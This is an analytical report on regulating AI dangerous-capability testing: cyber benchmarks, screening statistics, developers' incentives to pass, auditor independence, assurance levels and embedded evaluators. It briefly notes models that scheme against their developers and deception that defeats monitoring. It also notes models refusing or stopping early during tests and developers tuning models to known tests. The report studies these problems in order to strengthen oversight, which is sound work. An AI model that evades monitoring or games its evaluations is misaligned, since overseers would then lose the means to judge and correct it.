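*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects past flaws in widely used software. In the main task, the model receives the code and a short description of a flaw, and must write an input that crashes the faulty version but not the repaired one.

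| | HonestCyberEval | BountyBench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 14, in one program | 40, in 25 systems | 1,507, in 188 projects |
| Help given | The files with the flaw | From none to a full report | A description, in the main task |
| Published running cost | Under $10 to $327 per model | About $78 to $862 per agent | About $3,000 for a full run |
| Best original result | 13 of 14 triggered | 67.5% exploited, 90% patched | 22% reproduced |

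The BountyBench costs are sums of published figures that appear to be totals for each kind of task. They overlap with the costs for HonestCyberEval, so computing accounts for little of why BountyBench is more burdensome to run. Setup accounts for much more, since adding a system or a task to BountyBench can take tens of hours of manual work.

Mougan and colleagues treat HonestCyberEval as a light screening test, BountyBench as more realistic, and CyberGym as the most rigorous and expensive. They conclude that all three are on the frontier, because each can reach some level of effectiveness at a lower burden than the others. They base this conclusion on the tests' designs and did not measure effectiveness.

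Their claim that CyberGym offers highly realistic tests of "end-to-end discovery and exploitation" is doubtful. In its main task, the model gets a description of the flaw and only has to cause a crash, and Wang and colleagues list exploitation as future work. When they gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the code without the description, it reproduced only 3.5% of the flaws. Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026), who include several of CyberGym's creators, write in *CyberGym-E2E* that existing tests fail to capture the whole process. Their new test has 920 flaws for agents to find, demonstrate and patch.

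CyberGym is also limited to memory errors, mainly in C and C++ programs, whereas BountyBench covers nine of the ten categories in a standard list of web security risks. There is some evidence that CyberGym is valid. When Wang and colleagues had two models search current software for flaws, GPT-5, which had scored higher on the benchmark, found 22 previously unknown ones, while GPT-4.1 found seven. But a comparison of two models is weak support for their view that the test is a reliable proxy for real ability.

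CyberGym has enough tasks that a regulator can choose how much precision to pay for. If a model solves 20% of the tasks, a full run has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. A random subset of 300 tasks would cost about $600 and have a margin of about 4.5 points. Both margins treat the tasks as independent, so they are somewhat too narrow. The subset is enough if the regulator worries only about models that score above 50%. If the limit is 23%, the full run may be worth the extra $2,400.

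Mougan and colleagues admit that measuring how much a test reveals, and weighing that against its burden, is "an open challenge". A single measure isn't enough, because one test may reveal more about finding flaws and another more about exploiting them. They also haven't settled the minimum a test must meet to be suitable. A developer can therefore always argue that some less burdensome test is equally effective, and the regulator has no agreed way to prove otherwise. A test used to flag or clear models could be judged by the share of safe models and the share of dangerous models that pass it, but nobody knows those shares for the gravest risks.

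### Two-stage testing

A regulator can test some models more thoroughly than others. In 2024, Anthropic proposed a fast, automated first stage that developers would run on their own systems. It would cover many risks and err on the side of flagging too many models. Flagged models would then get a more thorough test, probably with experts trying to draw out their abilities.

Mougan and colleagues extend this to as many stages as the regulator needs. Testing might begin with multiple-choice questions, move on to realistic tasks with more time and better tools, and stop once the testers are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. In the cyber example, a regulator might require HonestCyberEval first and move to BountyBench or CyberGym only if there were signs of higher risk.

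The two proposals could treat an unclear result differently. Anthropic would test a model further if the screen spots a problem, while Mougan and colleagues would also do so if the result is inconclusive. In a policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one developer likewise promises in-depth testing if preliminary tests "cannot rule out" a hazardous ability. Testing further after an inconclusive result is safer, because a middling score may reveal no obvious problem without giving real reassurance.

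Under METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers well behind the leaders, a model must undergo thorough testing if it exceeds a set limit on any of several cheap benchmarks or has had special training on chemical or biological data. Suppose three screens each detect 80% of dangerous models and flag 10% of safe ones. If their errors are independent, flagging every model that fails at least one screen raises the detection rate to 99% and the false-alarm rate to 27%. Real benchmarks tend to miss the same models, so the gain in detection would be smaller.

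An easy test is a useful screen because a model that fails it is unlikely to be dangerous. If a model can't exploit a flaw when someone shows it the right file, it probably can't find and exploit one in a large program on its own. Suppose 5% of models are dangerous, and 98% of dangerous models and 40% of safe ones can do an easy task. Failing the task lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to about 0.2%. Passing raises it only to about 11%, because many safe models can do the task too.

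### When a low score misleads

A low score is reassuring only if the testers gave the model a fair chance to do well. Wang and colleagues turned off extended reasoning for most models to save money. GPT-5 reproduced 7.7% of the flaws with minimal reasoning and 22% with high reasoning. A regulator who flagged every model scoring above 10% would have cleared GPT-5 on the cheaper run.

Other low scores had nothing to do with skill. OpenAI's o4-mini solved only about 2.5% of CyberGym's tasks, and Wang and colleagues found that it often stopped early to ask the user for confirmation. In BountyBench, OpenAI's o3 patched 90% of the flaws in the company's own coding tool but only 35% in the researchers' simpler agent. But o3 also refused more often in the coding tool, 14.1% of the time compared with 0.37% in the simpler agent.

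Testing a model in several set-ups helps show what it can do. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in four agent programs. The programs had similar success rates, but together they solved 18.4% of the tasks, nearly twice as many as the best one alone.

METR's template sets two conditions for treating failure as strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The task must be one that any model with the ability could almost certainly do. The model must also keep failing after a serious effort to get it to succeed, like one an attacker with its weights might make. That could include retraining it on harmful tasks and giving it the best available tools. Even then, someone may later find a better way to get the model to succeed. OpenAI's policy treats the result of any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on them, according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its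 Preparedness Framework*.

Running a model with more reasoning is too expensive for a screen, so the screen needs a lower limit to allow for how much that reasoning could raise the score. If a score of 21% would be worrying and more reasoning can triple a model's score, a run with minimal reasoning should flag anything above 7%. This limit would also cause more false alarms, because most of the models that Wang and colleagues tried gained much less from extra reasoning than GPT-5 did.

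### How a failing screen can look like a saving

Suppose a regulator has 100 models to judge, five of which are dangerous. A screen costs $20,000 per model and flags 30% of the safe ones. A thorough test costs $2 million per model and finds every danger. The table compares testing every model thoroughly with screening first, using either a good screen or a poor one. Fractions in the table are averages.

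| | Thorough test for all | Screen with 95% detection | Screen with 60% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of screening | None | $2 million | $2 million |
| Dangerous models flagged, of 5 | – | 4.75 | 3 |
| Safe models flagged, of 95 | – | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| Cost of thorough tests | $200 million | $66.5 million | $63 million |
| Total cost | $200 million | $68.5 million | $65 million |
| Dangerous models cleared | 0 | 0.25 | 2 |

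The good screen saves $131.5 million and misses a dangerous model about once in every four rounds of 100 models. If its detection rate falls to 60%, the total cost drops by another $3.5 million because fewer dangerous models go on to thorough testing. Judged on cost alone, a screen that flagged nothing would look best, at only $2 million.

The regulator wouldn't see the fault in its other records. The thorough tests would find about three dangerous models instead of about five, and the regulator could easily conclude that fewer models were dangerous.

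If each dangerous model that gets through does $100 million of damage, the good screen costs $93.5 million in total, including that damage, compared with $200 million for testing every model thoroughly. The poor screen costs $265 million, so it is worse than having no screen. If the damage is more than about $526 million per model, even the good screen isn't worth using, provided there are enough experts to test every model thoroughly. A model that could help someone start an epidemic might well do more damage than that.

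### Thorough tests of randomly chosen models

The regulator can detect a failing screen by giving the thorough test to a random sample of the models it cleared. The poor screen clears about 68 models, two of them dangerous. Testing ten of the 68 costs $20 million and has a 27% chance of catching at least one of the two. After five such rounds, the chance is about 80%. With the good screen, the chance after five rounds is only about 17%, so finding a dangerous model is a serious warning about the screen. Either screen plus the checks costs less than $90 million a round, under half the price of giving every model the thorough test.

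The results also give a rough estimate of the screen's detection rate. Suppose that over five rounds the thorough tests confirm that 15 of the models the screen flagged are dangerous, and find one more dangerous model among 50 chosen at random from the roughly 340 it cleared. Each randomly chosen model represents about seven cleared ones, so the screen probably missed about seven dangerous models and detected 15 of 22, or 68%. Because this estimate depends on a single missed model, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 99%. That range is too wide to publish as a detection rate, but the result is reason enough to examine the screen.

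Finding no dangerous models is weaker evidence. If all 50 checks are clean, as many as 6% of the cleared models could still be dangerous, or about 20 of the 340. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 clean checks and cost $600 million. Random checks can therefore expose a bad screen over several years, but at this price they can't show that a screen is reliable. Trying the screen on models with planted faults costs less and reveals problems sooner.

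The choice of models has to be random. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports that outside assessors who repeat a developer's tests usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. This is sensible for finding mistakes, but it can't show how many dangerous models are among those that looked comfortably safe. A regulator could find mistakes and estimate the number of dangerous models by checking half of the close calls and one in ten of the rest, all picked at random. Each dangerous model found among the close calls would then count as two in the estimate, and each one found among the rest would count as ten.

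OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) combines frequent automated tests with "periodic deeper dives that validate those scalable evaluations", which *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes as led by experts. A single developer releases too few models to estimate a detection rate this way, but a regulator could pool results from many developers if they all used the same screen.

### When capable models trip every screen

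A screen saves money only if it clears enough models. If it flags all 100 in the example, the regulator pays $202 million, $2 million more than with no screen. HonestCyberEval may already flag every frontier model, since OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, solved 13 of its 14 tasks.

More expensive tests can saturate too. Less than four months after the *Science* article, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview "essentially saturates" CyberGym. A test can saturate well below 100% because some tasks are faulty. Epoch AI found that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw. Saturation also helped hide that Mythos Preview was much better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at exploiting flaws. The two models looked similar on tests near their ceiling,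 but newer and harder tests showed the difference.

Raising the score that triggers a thorough test would save money, but it would also miss more of the dangerous models. Making the screening tasks harder is better. Zhang and colleagues designed BountyBench so that testers can give fewer hints as agents improve, and CyberGym's testers can withhold the description of the flaw.

New tests can also cover a wider range of difficulty. FrontierCyber, from the security company Irregular, asks models to attack real software and hardware without planted flaws. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none of the elite ones, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%, so the test still separates strong models, although Astra's better result on hard challenges than on medium ones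 casts some doubt on the grading. (Another author of the *Science* article declares a financial stake in Irregular.)

A harder test can't replace the easy screen for judging that a model is safe. A model that fails an elite challenge may still be dangerous, because much easier attacks can also do serious damage.

A regulator could instead send frontier models straight to the thorough test and screen only the others. If 20 of the 100 models are at the frontier, skipping their screens saves only $400,000, but they reach the experts sooner. The experts also don't have to repeat the thorough test for each small update. Under METR's template, a developer that has crossed the limits repeats the full evaluation at least every six months, and whenever a model has at least four times the effective training compute of the last one evaluated.

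The developer can also concede that its model has the dangerous ability. Then nobody has to spend $2 million proving it, and the experts can test whether the safeguards prevent misuse.

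## Setting the pass mark and choosing the tester when the developer wants to pass

A developer decides whether to submit a model for testing, which the examples so far have ignored. A test that bad models can pass by luck will attract more of them. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) works out how the pass mark affects the decision to submit. The paper is about drugs that need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but the reasoning applies to any developer that pays for a test in the hope of selling a product.

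### When a bad product is worth testing

Suppose a company knows that its drug doesn't work. A clinical trial costs $10 million, and 5% of useless drugs pass it by luck, compared with 80% of drugs that work.

Suppose a trial costs $10 million, and useless drugs have a 5% chance of passing while working drugs have an 80% chance. If approval would bring a profit of $100 million, a 5% chance of passing is worth $5 million. A company that knows its drug is useless would lose $5 million on average by running the trial, so it doesn't run it, and every approved drug works. If approval would bring $1 billion, the company would gain $40 million on average, so it runs the trial. With 20 useless drugs for every one that works, one useless drug is then approved for every 0.8 working drugs, so 56% of approved drugs are useless.

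A developer with a bad product therefore gains from taking the test when:

false-pass rate × profit from passing > cost of the test

To deter companies from submitting bad products, the regulator has to keep the false-pass rate below the company's cost divided by its profit if the product passes. With a cost of $10 million, that limit is 10% when the profit is $100 million and 1% when it is $1 billion. At the $1 billion profit, lowering the false-pass rate from 5% to 0.5% would turn the company's average gain of $40 million into an average loss of $5 million.

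A stricter pass mark also fails more good products. If the results follow a bell curve, the same trial with a false-pass rate of 0.5% would pass only about 46% of the drugs that work, instead of 80%. Getting back to 80% would take nearly twice as many patients.

The condition also means the same test can deter a small developer and attract a large one. Suppose a $1 million test clears 5% of dangerous models. A developer that expects to make $10 million from a dangerous model won't take the test, because its chance of passing is worth only $500,000. For a developer that expects to make $1 billion, the same chance is worth $50 million. This is a reason to test the richest developers more strictly, apart from what they can afford.

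Bates and colleagues apply the condition to the FDA, assuming that the final trials cost $50 million. If two trials both have to succeed, a useless drug has a 1 in 1,600 chance of approval, so testing one is profitable only if approval would earn the company around $100 billion. If one success out of two is enough, the chance rises to 4.9%, and testing a useless drug with a potential profit of $10 billion earns $444 million on average. The FDA has occasionally accepted evidence that weak, as when it approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one. The calculations estimate whether testing useless drugs would be profitable, not how often companies do it, and they leave out lawsuits, reputational damage and the FDA's other checks.

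Bates and colleagues propose capping the developer's profit and raising the cap when the evidence is stronger. For a $10 million trial, a result that 5% of useless drugs would achieve could allow a profit of up to $200 million, and one that 1% would achieve could allow up to $1 billion. In both cases a useless drug would make at most $10 million on average, which only covers the cost of the trial. They prove that schemes of this kind give the regulator the best worst-case protection when it doesn't know how many bad products there are. The FDA doesn't cap profits, but an AI regulator could impose a similar limit by restricting how many customers a lightly tested model can reach.

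### What this demands of an easy test

If passing a $200,000 test would earn a developer $1 billion in profit, the test needs a false-pass rate below 0.02% to deter a developer with a dangerous model. It would have to miss fewer than one dangerous model in 5,000, whereas even the thorough test in this report's first example missed one in ten. Nobody could confirm such a low rate either, because by the rule of three the test would have to be run on about 15,000 dangerous models and catch them all. Even the $1 million testing programme costed earlier would need a rate below 0.1%.

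If the government pays for the test, the developer's cost falls almost to zero, and so does the limit. Public funding keeps small developers in the market, but it removes what little deterrence the cost provided. A very high fee would restore the deterrence but drive out small developers with safe models.

A better option is a deposit that the developer loses only if its model fails. Suppose the $200,000 test clears 10% of dangerous models and the profit is $1 billion. With a deposit of about $111 million, a developer that knowingly submitted a dangerous model would lose money on average. A developer whose safe model had a 5% chance of failing would lose about $5.5 million of its deposit on average. If the profit were $5 million, a deposit of about $330,000 would be enough. But a deposit can't make up for a weak test. If the test cleared 60% of dangerous models, the deposit would have to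 be about $1.5 billion, which is more than the developer hoped to earn.

### Retries and penalties for later harm

A 5% chance at $100 million is worth $5 million, so the company in the first example won't pay $10 million to test a useless drug. Now suppose the $10 million buys three independent attempts. The chance that a useless drug passes at least once is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, which is worth about $14 million, so the company runs the trial. If it could retry for free without limit, the drug would eventually pass. Charging the full $10 million for each attempt removes the incentive to retry, because the company loses $5 million on average each time.

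Luck matters less when an AI model retakes a test, because it will mostly give the same answers. But a developer can alter the model between attempts, and if the questions are public, it can test and adjust the model in private until it passes, and only then submit it. The regulator sees a single attempt, and the official false-pass rate no longer applies. Keeping the questions private prevents this rehearsal, and for official retries the regulator can use new questions and count the earlier results too. Bates and colleagues describe a version with several rounds in which a poor early result lowers the profit that a later success allows.

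Penalties for later harm reduce what a false pass is worth. The condition becomes:

false-pass rate × (profit − expected penalty) > cost of the test

In the $1 billion example, with a $10 million test and a 5% false-pass rate, the expected penalty has to be at least $800 million to deter the developer from submitting a bad product. If there is a 10% chance that the product causes harm that is traced to the developer, the penalty itself has to be $8 billion. A company with only $500 million can't pay that. Its expected loss is at most $50 million, so it takes the test anyway. Penalties therefore work best on rich companies and on harms that are easy to trace, and they do little to prevent a catastrophe that costs more than any company owns.

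### Requirements that no scheme can enforce

Some requirements are hard to enforce however the regulator sets fees and rewards. A regulator that can see only a model's behaviour may want a scheme that makes entry profitable for every developer that meets a requirement and unprofitable for every developer that breaks it. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) prove that such a scheme is possible only if the failing cases form a "closed, convex set". This means that any random mixture of failing models must also count as failing, as must a model exactly on the limit.

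A checklist can break this rule even if every item on it is sound. Suppose a service must refuse more than 70% of dangerous requests about hacking and more than 70% of those about biology.

| | Refuses hacking requests | Refuses biology requests | Meets both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model G | 95% | 55% | No |
| Model H | 55% | 95% | No |
| Service that picks G or H at random for each request | 75% | 75% | Yes |

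The regulator could enforce either limit alone, because mixing models that refuse at most 70% of hacking requests can't produce a service that refuses more than 70%. But it can't enforce both at once by rewarding a developer according to the answers it sees. Suppose the entry fee is $10 million, and G would earn $8 million on average and H $9 million. The mixed service would then earn $8.5 million. Any reward that keeps out both G and H therefore also keeps out the mixed service, even though that service meets both limits.

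Singh and colleagues suggest two ways round this. The regulator can treat every mixture of failing models as failing, which excludes some developers that meet the requirement. It can also replace the checklist with a weighted average, but then good refusals in hacking can make up for poor ones in biology.

The theorem's averaging argument applies only to rewards based on single pieces of evidence. A regulator that collects thousands of independent answers before deciding can measure both refusal rates, and can then tell the mixed service from G and H if the service is well within the limits. Mixing still matters for safety, because if G always answers a particular dangerous request, an attacker can repeat it until the service uses G, which takes two tries on average. Testers should therefore examine each model behind a service as well as the service as a whole.

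Singh and colleagues also tried a scheme that satisfies their condition, using models that sort bird pictures into land birds and waterbirds. In the training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water, so a model could do well by looking at the background. The rewards for the model that had learned this shortcut never covered its entry fee of 15 units, while a model trained to handle unusual pictures reached the maximum reward of 250. This was an easy case because the researchers defined failure partly by using the shortcut model, and a regulator looking for an unfamiliar danger has no such model.

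### How AI differs from the model

Bates and colleagues assume that a company knows whether its product is bad, and they call this assumption a major limitation. AI developers often don't know. In the calculator hacking study described earlier, OpenAI's researchers underestimated a fault in their company's model about twentyfold.

Deterrence is weaker when the developer is unsure whether its product is bad. If the test costs $10 million and the profit from passing is $100 million, a developer that is certain its product is bad won't take the test. One that is 90% sure has a 12.5% chance of passing, because the product may turn out to be good, and that chance is worth $12.5 million, so it takes the test. The developer would have to be more than 93% sure to stay away, and one that has avoided looking for dangers will never be that sure. The test's cost divided by the profit is therefore the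 loosest false-pass rate a regulator should consider. Bates and colleagues accept that the rate may need to be stricter, but they don't work out by how much. Deterrence also does nothing to stop developers from submitting dangerous models in good faith, so the test has to catch those too.

The model also assumes that a product earns nothing without approval. Most tests of frontier AI models are voluntary, so a developer that expects to fail one can skip it. It can also profit from an unreleased model by using it inside the company.

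Finally, a developer can retrain a model that fails its test or strengthen its safeguards, whereas a drug that fails its trial remains a bad drug. Failing is therefore useful if it leads the developer to fix the danger. The developer might instead fix only the model's answers to the test, which is another reason to use new questions for each retry.

### Who chooses and pays the tester

A good pass mark is little use if the tester has a reason to report a pass. Suppose an evaluator earns $500,000 a year from a developer and thinks that a damning report would cut the chance of the contract being renewed from 90% to 50%. Publishing the report would cost the evaluator $200,000 of expected income, even if the current fee doesn't depend on the result.

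Letting the developer choose the evaluator can also raise the false-pass rate. Suppose three evaluators miss 10%, 20% and 50% of dangerous models. The false-pass rate averages 27% if the regulator assigns one at random, but it is 50% if the developer chooses the most lenient.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says auditors should disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms and avoid depending on one client for much of their income. Other professions often cap one client's share at 10% or 15% of annual fees. That would be hard to meet in frontier AI because there are so few developers, and an auditor with three equal clients would get a third of its income from each.

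Brundage and colleagues also want alternatives to payment by the audited company, such as payment by insurers, business customers, a regulator-run fund, or an industry levy. They think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention because both benefit from an accurate result. But an insurer has less reason to care about damage beyond its policy limit, so it may be a poor judge of catastrophic risk. They recommend no particular system, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

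A levy would also burden small developers less than a fixed fee would. If developers with combined revenue of $100 billion paid 0.01% of it, the levy would raise $10 million a year, as much as CAISSI's whole budget. A developer with revenue of $5 million would pay $500.

Even an evaluator that takes no payment from developers, such as METR, depends on them for access. Buck, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood, says that his organisation relies less on official relationships with developers and could survive losing them. Such an organisation can criticise developers more freely but may get less access.

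Evaluators must also decide what to conclude when a developer refuses access. Suppose three developers deserve scores of 9, 6 and 3, and the evaluator gives a 6 to any developer that refuses. The worst developer gains three points by refusing. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors assume the worst when a company has no good reason to refuse, as financial auditors do. Buck points out that such scores no longer represent the evaluator's best estimate, which makes them easier to dismiss. AI Lab Watch, a site that rated developers' safety practices, initially marked Google down on security for disclosing little, and some staff at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible. The evaluator could instead publish its best estimate and the refusal separately, and the regulator could withhold a pass until the developer grants access.

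### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers can tell how far to trust an audit's conclusion. The audits they propose cover the company as well as its models, including its security, computing hardware and decision-making.

| Level | Time and access | Rough cost | What a clean result supports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
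| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of a model and some internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Standard tests found no sign of a given danger in one system | Abilities that are hard to draw out; anything the company hides |
| AAL-2 | Months; deeper access, internal records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | The company tested as it said and followed its own rules in the areas sampled | Secret training runs; sustained concealment |
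| AAL-3 | Years; full access to every model and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | There are no large hidden training runs or serious safety gaps | Deception sophisticated enough to defeat the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | The company complies even if it is trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

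Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates highly uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for models within about a year of the best and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible but might both be possible in 2027 with enough investment. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, so they have an interest in demand for these audits.

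The two levels that Brundage and colleagues recommend are weakest against a developer that wants to pass. An AAL-1 auditor accepts most of what the company says. An AAL-2 auditor checks more of it directly but still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. Both can catch carelessness, and AAL-2 can also catch a company that reports only its favourable results. But neither can rule out that a developer with billions at stake is hiding a dangerous model. An audit would cover most deliberate concealment only at AAL-3 or above, and Brundage and colleagues say that someone other than the company must fund audits at that level.

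The scale also combines two jobs: producing new facts, for example by attacking a model, and judging what a body of evidence implies about risk. Buck criticises *Frontier AI Auditing* for this, since the jobs require different skills and might suit different organisations. The paper partly allows for these differences by having a lead auditor hire specialists. A regulator should still say which job it is paying for, because a skilled attack on one safeguard doesn't show that the company as a whole is managing its risks.

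### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let evaluators work inside their companies. Nobody forced them to, so the terms give some idea of what developers will accept voluntarily.

METR's six staff at Anthropic have the highest of three tiers of access. Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing the redacted information, according to Reuters. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can also publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, reviewing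 the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

Buck calls it "evidence-laundering" when an assessor turns private evidence into a public conclusion, as METR had to do with much of its October assessment of Anthropic. He doesn't mean the term as a criticism, but the more readers have to trust the assessor, the more it matters who chose and paid the assessor.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six people would struggle just to read what Anthropic produces. Experience at OpenAI supports his concern. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*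 (2026) reports that three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack with a total of six days on site. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

OpenAI signed agreements with four "embedded assessors" on 16 November. It presents them as supporting its commitments under the voluntary White House accord.

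| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards success | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment is under discussion |
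| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Critics compared these terms with a promise that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September to give evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team and can choose which of its staff they speak to. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether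 OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also accused the company of retreating from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. The three may well have a grievance against the company, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its own announcement that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed, which supports part of their complaint.

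OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list. A short pilot is a reasonable way to start, and four months of access to unreleased models, training data and researchers is much more than the four days SecureBio had with Astra. But the pilot's scope limits what its results can show. A clean report from METR would apply to only one training run, and a clean report from Transluce would mean that OpenAI's tests are well designed, not that its models passed them.

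Apollo's publication terms could be useful to a regulator that wants to protect secrets without letting a company suppress bad news. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

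## Writing the test into law and revising it when it stops working

Anthropic and OpenAI give evaluators access voluntarily, so they can also change the terms. Legislators who want testing to continue even if a company stops cooperating have to make it a legal duty. They can require a specific test, state-of-the-art tests, an argument from the developer that its system is safe, or an audit of the developer's own safety plan.

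### Four ways to write the duty

A law that names a specific test is the easiest kind to administer. Suppose a law bans the release of any model that completes more than 20% of a particular set of hacking tasks. An official with no technical training can compare a score with a limit, and a small developer knows exactly what it has to do. But a rule can prescribe an exact calculation and still reveal little, as New York City's hiring audits showed. Developers can also tune their models to a known test, and replacing the test may take a vote of the legislature. The regulator can detect this tuning by occasionally running a different test of the same danger. If the share of models within the legal limit rises from 60% to 95% while the share that pass the other test stays at 60%, developers have probably tuned their models to the named test without making them safer.

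A law that requires state-of-the-art tests doesn't need amending whenever researchers invent a better one. But the regulator must know the field well enough to tell developers when their tests are out of date, and developers can't be sure in advance that they have complied. The best available test may also be poor. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. If the regulator accepted whatever the leading developers already do, the requirement would become a formality, and their reports would list the same tests year after year, even after researchers had published better ones.

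A law can instead require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. This suits models that no standard test fits. It is the hardest duty to administer, because officials have to find the flaws in an argument written by people who know the model far better than they do. A long argument is also weaker than it looks. If it depends on five independent claims that are each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only 77%. The duty has become a formality if developers reuse the same text for models with very different abilities, or if no developer ever concludes that a model isn't safe enough.

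Auditing whether a developer followed its own plan takes less work for the regulator, who can read the auditor's opinion instead of judging the tests. But the developer then decides what the auditor checks. Suppose one developer promises 12 specific tests and completes 11, while another promises "appropriate testing" and runs two. An auditor who checks only whether they kept their promises will find a breach at the first company and none at the second. This gives developers a reason to make vaguer promises. A regulator can watch for this by counting the measurable commitments in each new version of a plan.

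### The rules in December 2026

None of the main rules for frontier models specifies a particular test. The EU combines state-of-the-art tests with a safety argument, while the American rules mostly rely on the developer's own plan.

| Rule | Who defines the test | Who runs it | Who is exempt | What a bad result triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The developer, to a state-of-the-art standard | The developer and usually an outside evaluator | Developers of less advanced models; small firms get partial relief | The developer must withhold, restrict or recall the model until the risk is acceptable |
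| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, in its own plan | The developer; an outside auditor checks compliance every year | Developers below $500 million in revenue | Publication of audit results; penalties for breaking the law |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer | The developer | Smaller developers, under similar thresholds | Disclosure |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The auditor, drawing on published standards | A registered auditor, if the company wants an audit | Everyone, because audits are optional | The audit report lists fixes; a court may consider the audit |
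| White House accord | The companies | The company and an outside evaluator | Companies that haven't signed | The company fixes the problem, and a board committee oversees this |

### The EU code of practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers developers one way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. They can choose another way, and following the code doesn't conclusively prove that they have complied. The code's safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", such as those that could help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks.

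Measure 1.2 sets up two levels of testing. Throughout a model's life, the developer runs "lighter-touch" tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. Before release, it must also carry out a full assessment, for which Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art" tests and some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. A developer can use less advanced methods if those methods conclusively rule out a risk. Mougan and colleagues cite Measure 1.2 as consistent with their proposal to begin with tests that are easy to run and add more demanding ones as needed.

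Appendix 3 says how good the tests must be. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the code, gives the details:

- Results must be accurate within the test, hold outside it and be reproducible.
- Testers must try at least as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as the attackers they are worried about.
- Testers should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, where appropriate.
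- Testers need enough time, and at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks.

These requirements are rigorous, but checking them takes judgement. The developer has to give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If 10% of the answers were graded wrongly, five samples would have a 41% chance of including at least one of them. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and 30 would raise the chance to 96%.

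An outside evaluator must normally test the model too. A developer can go without one if it searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still failed to appoint a qualified evaluator. Developers might use this exception often, since there are only a few dozen private evaluators. The AI Office could see how often it is used, because each developer that uses it has to justify doing so.

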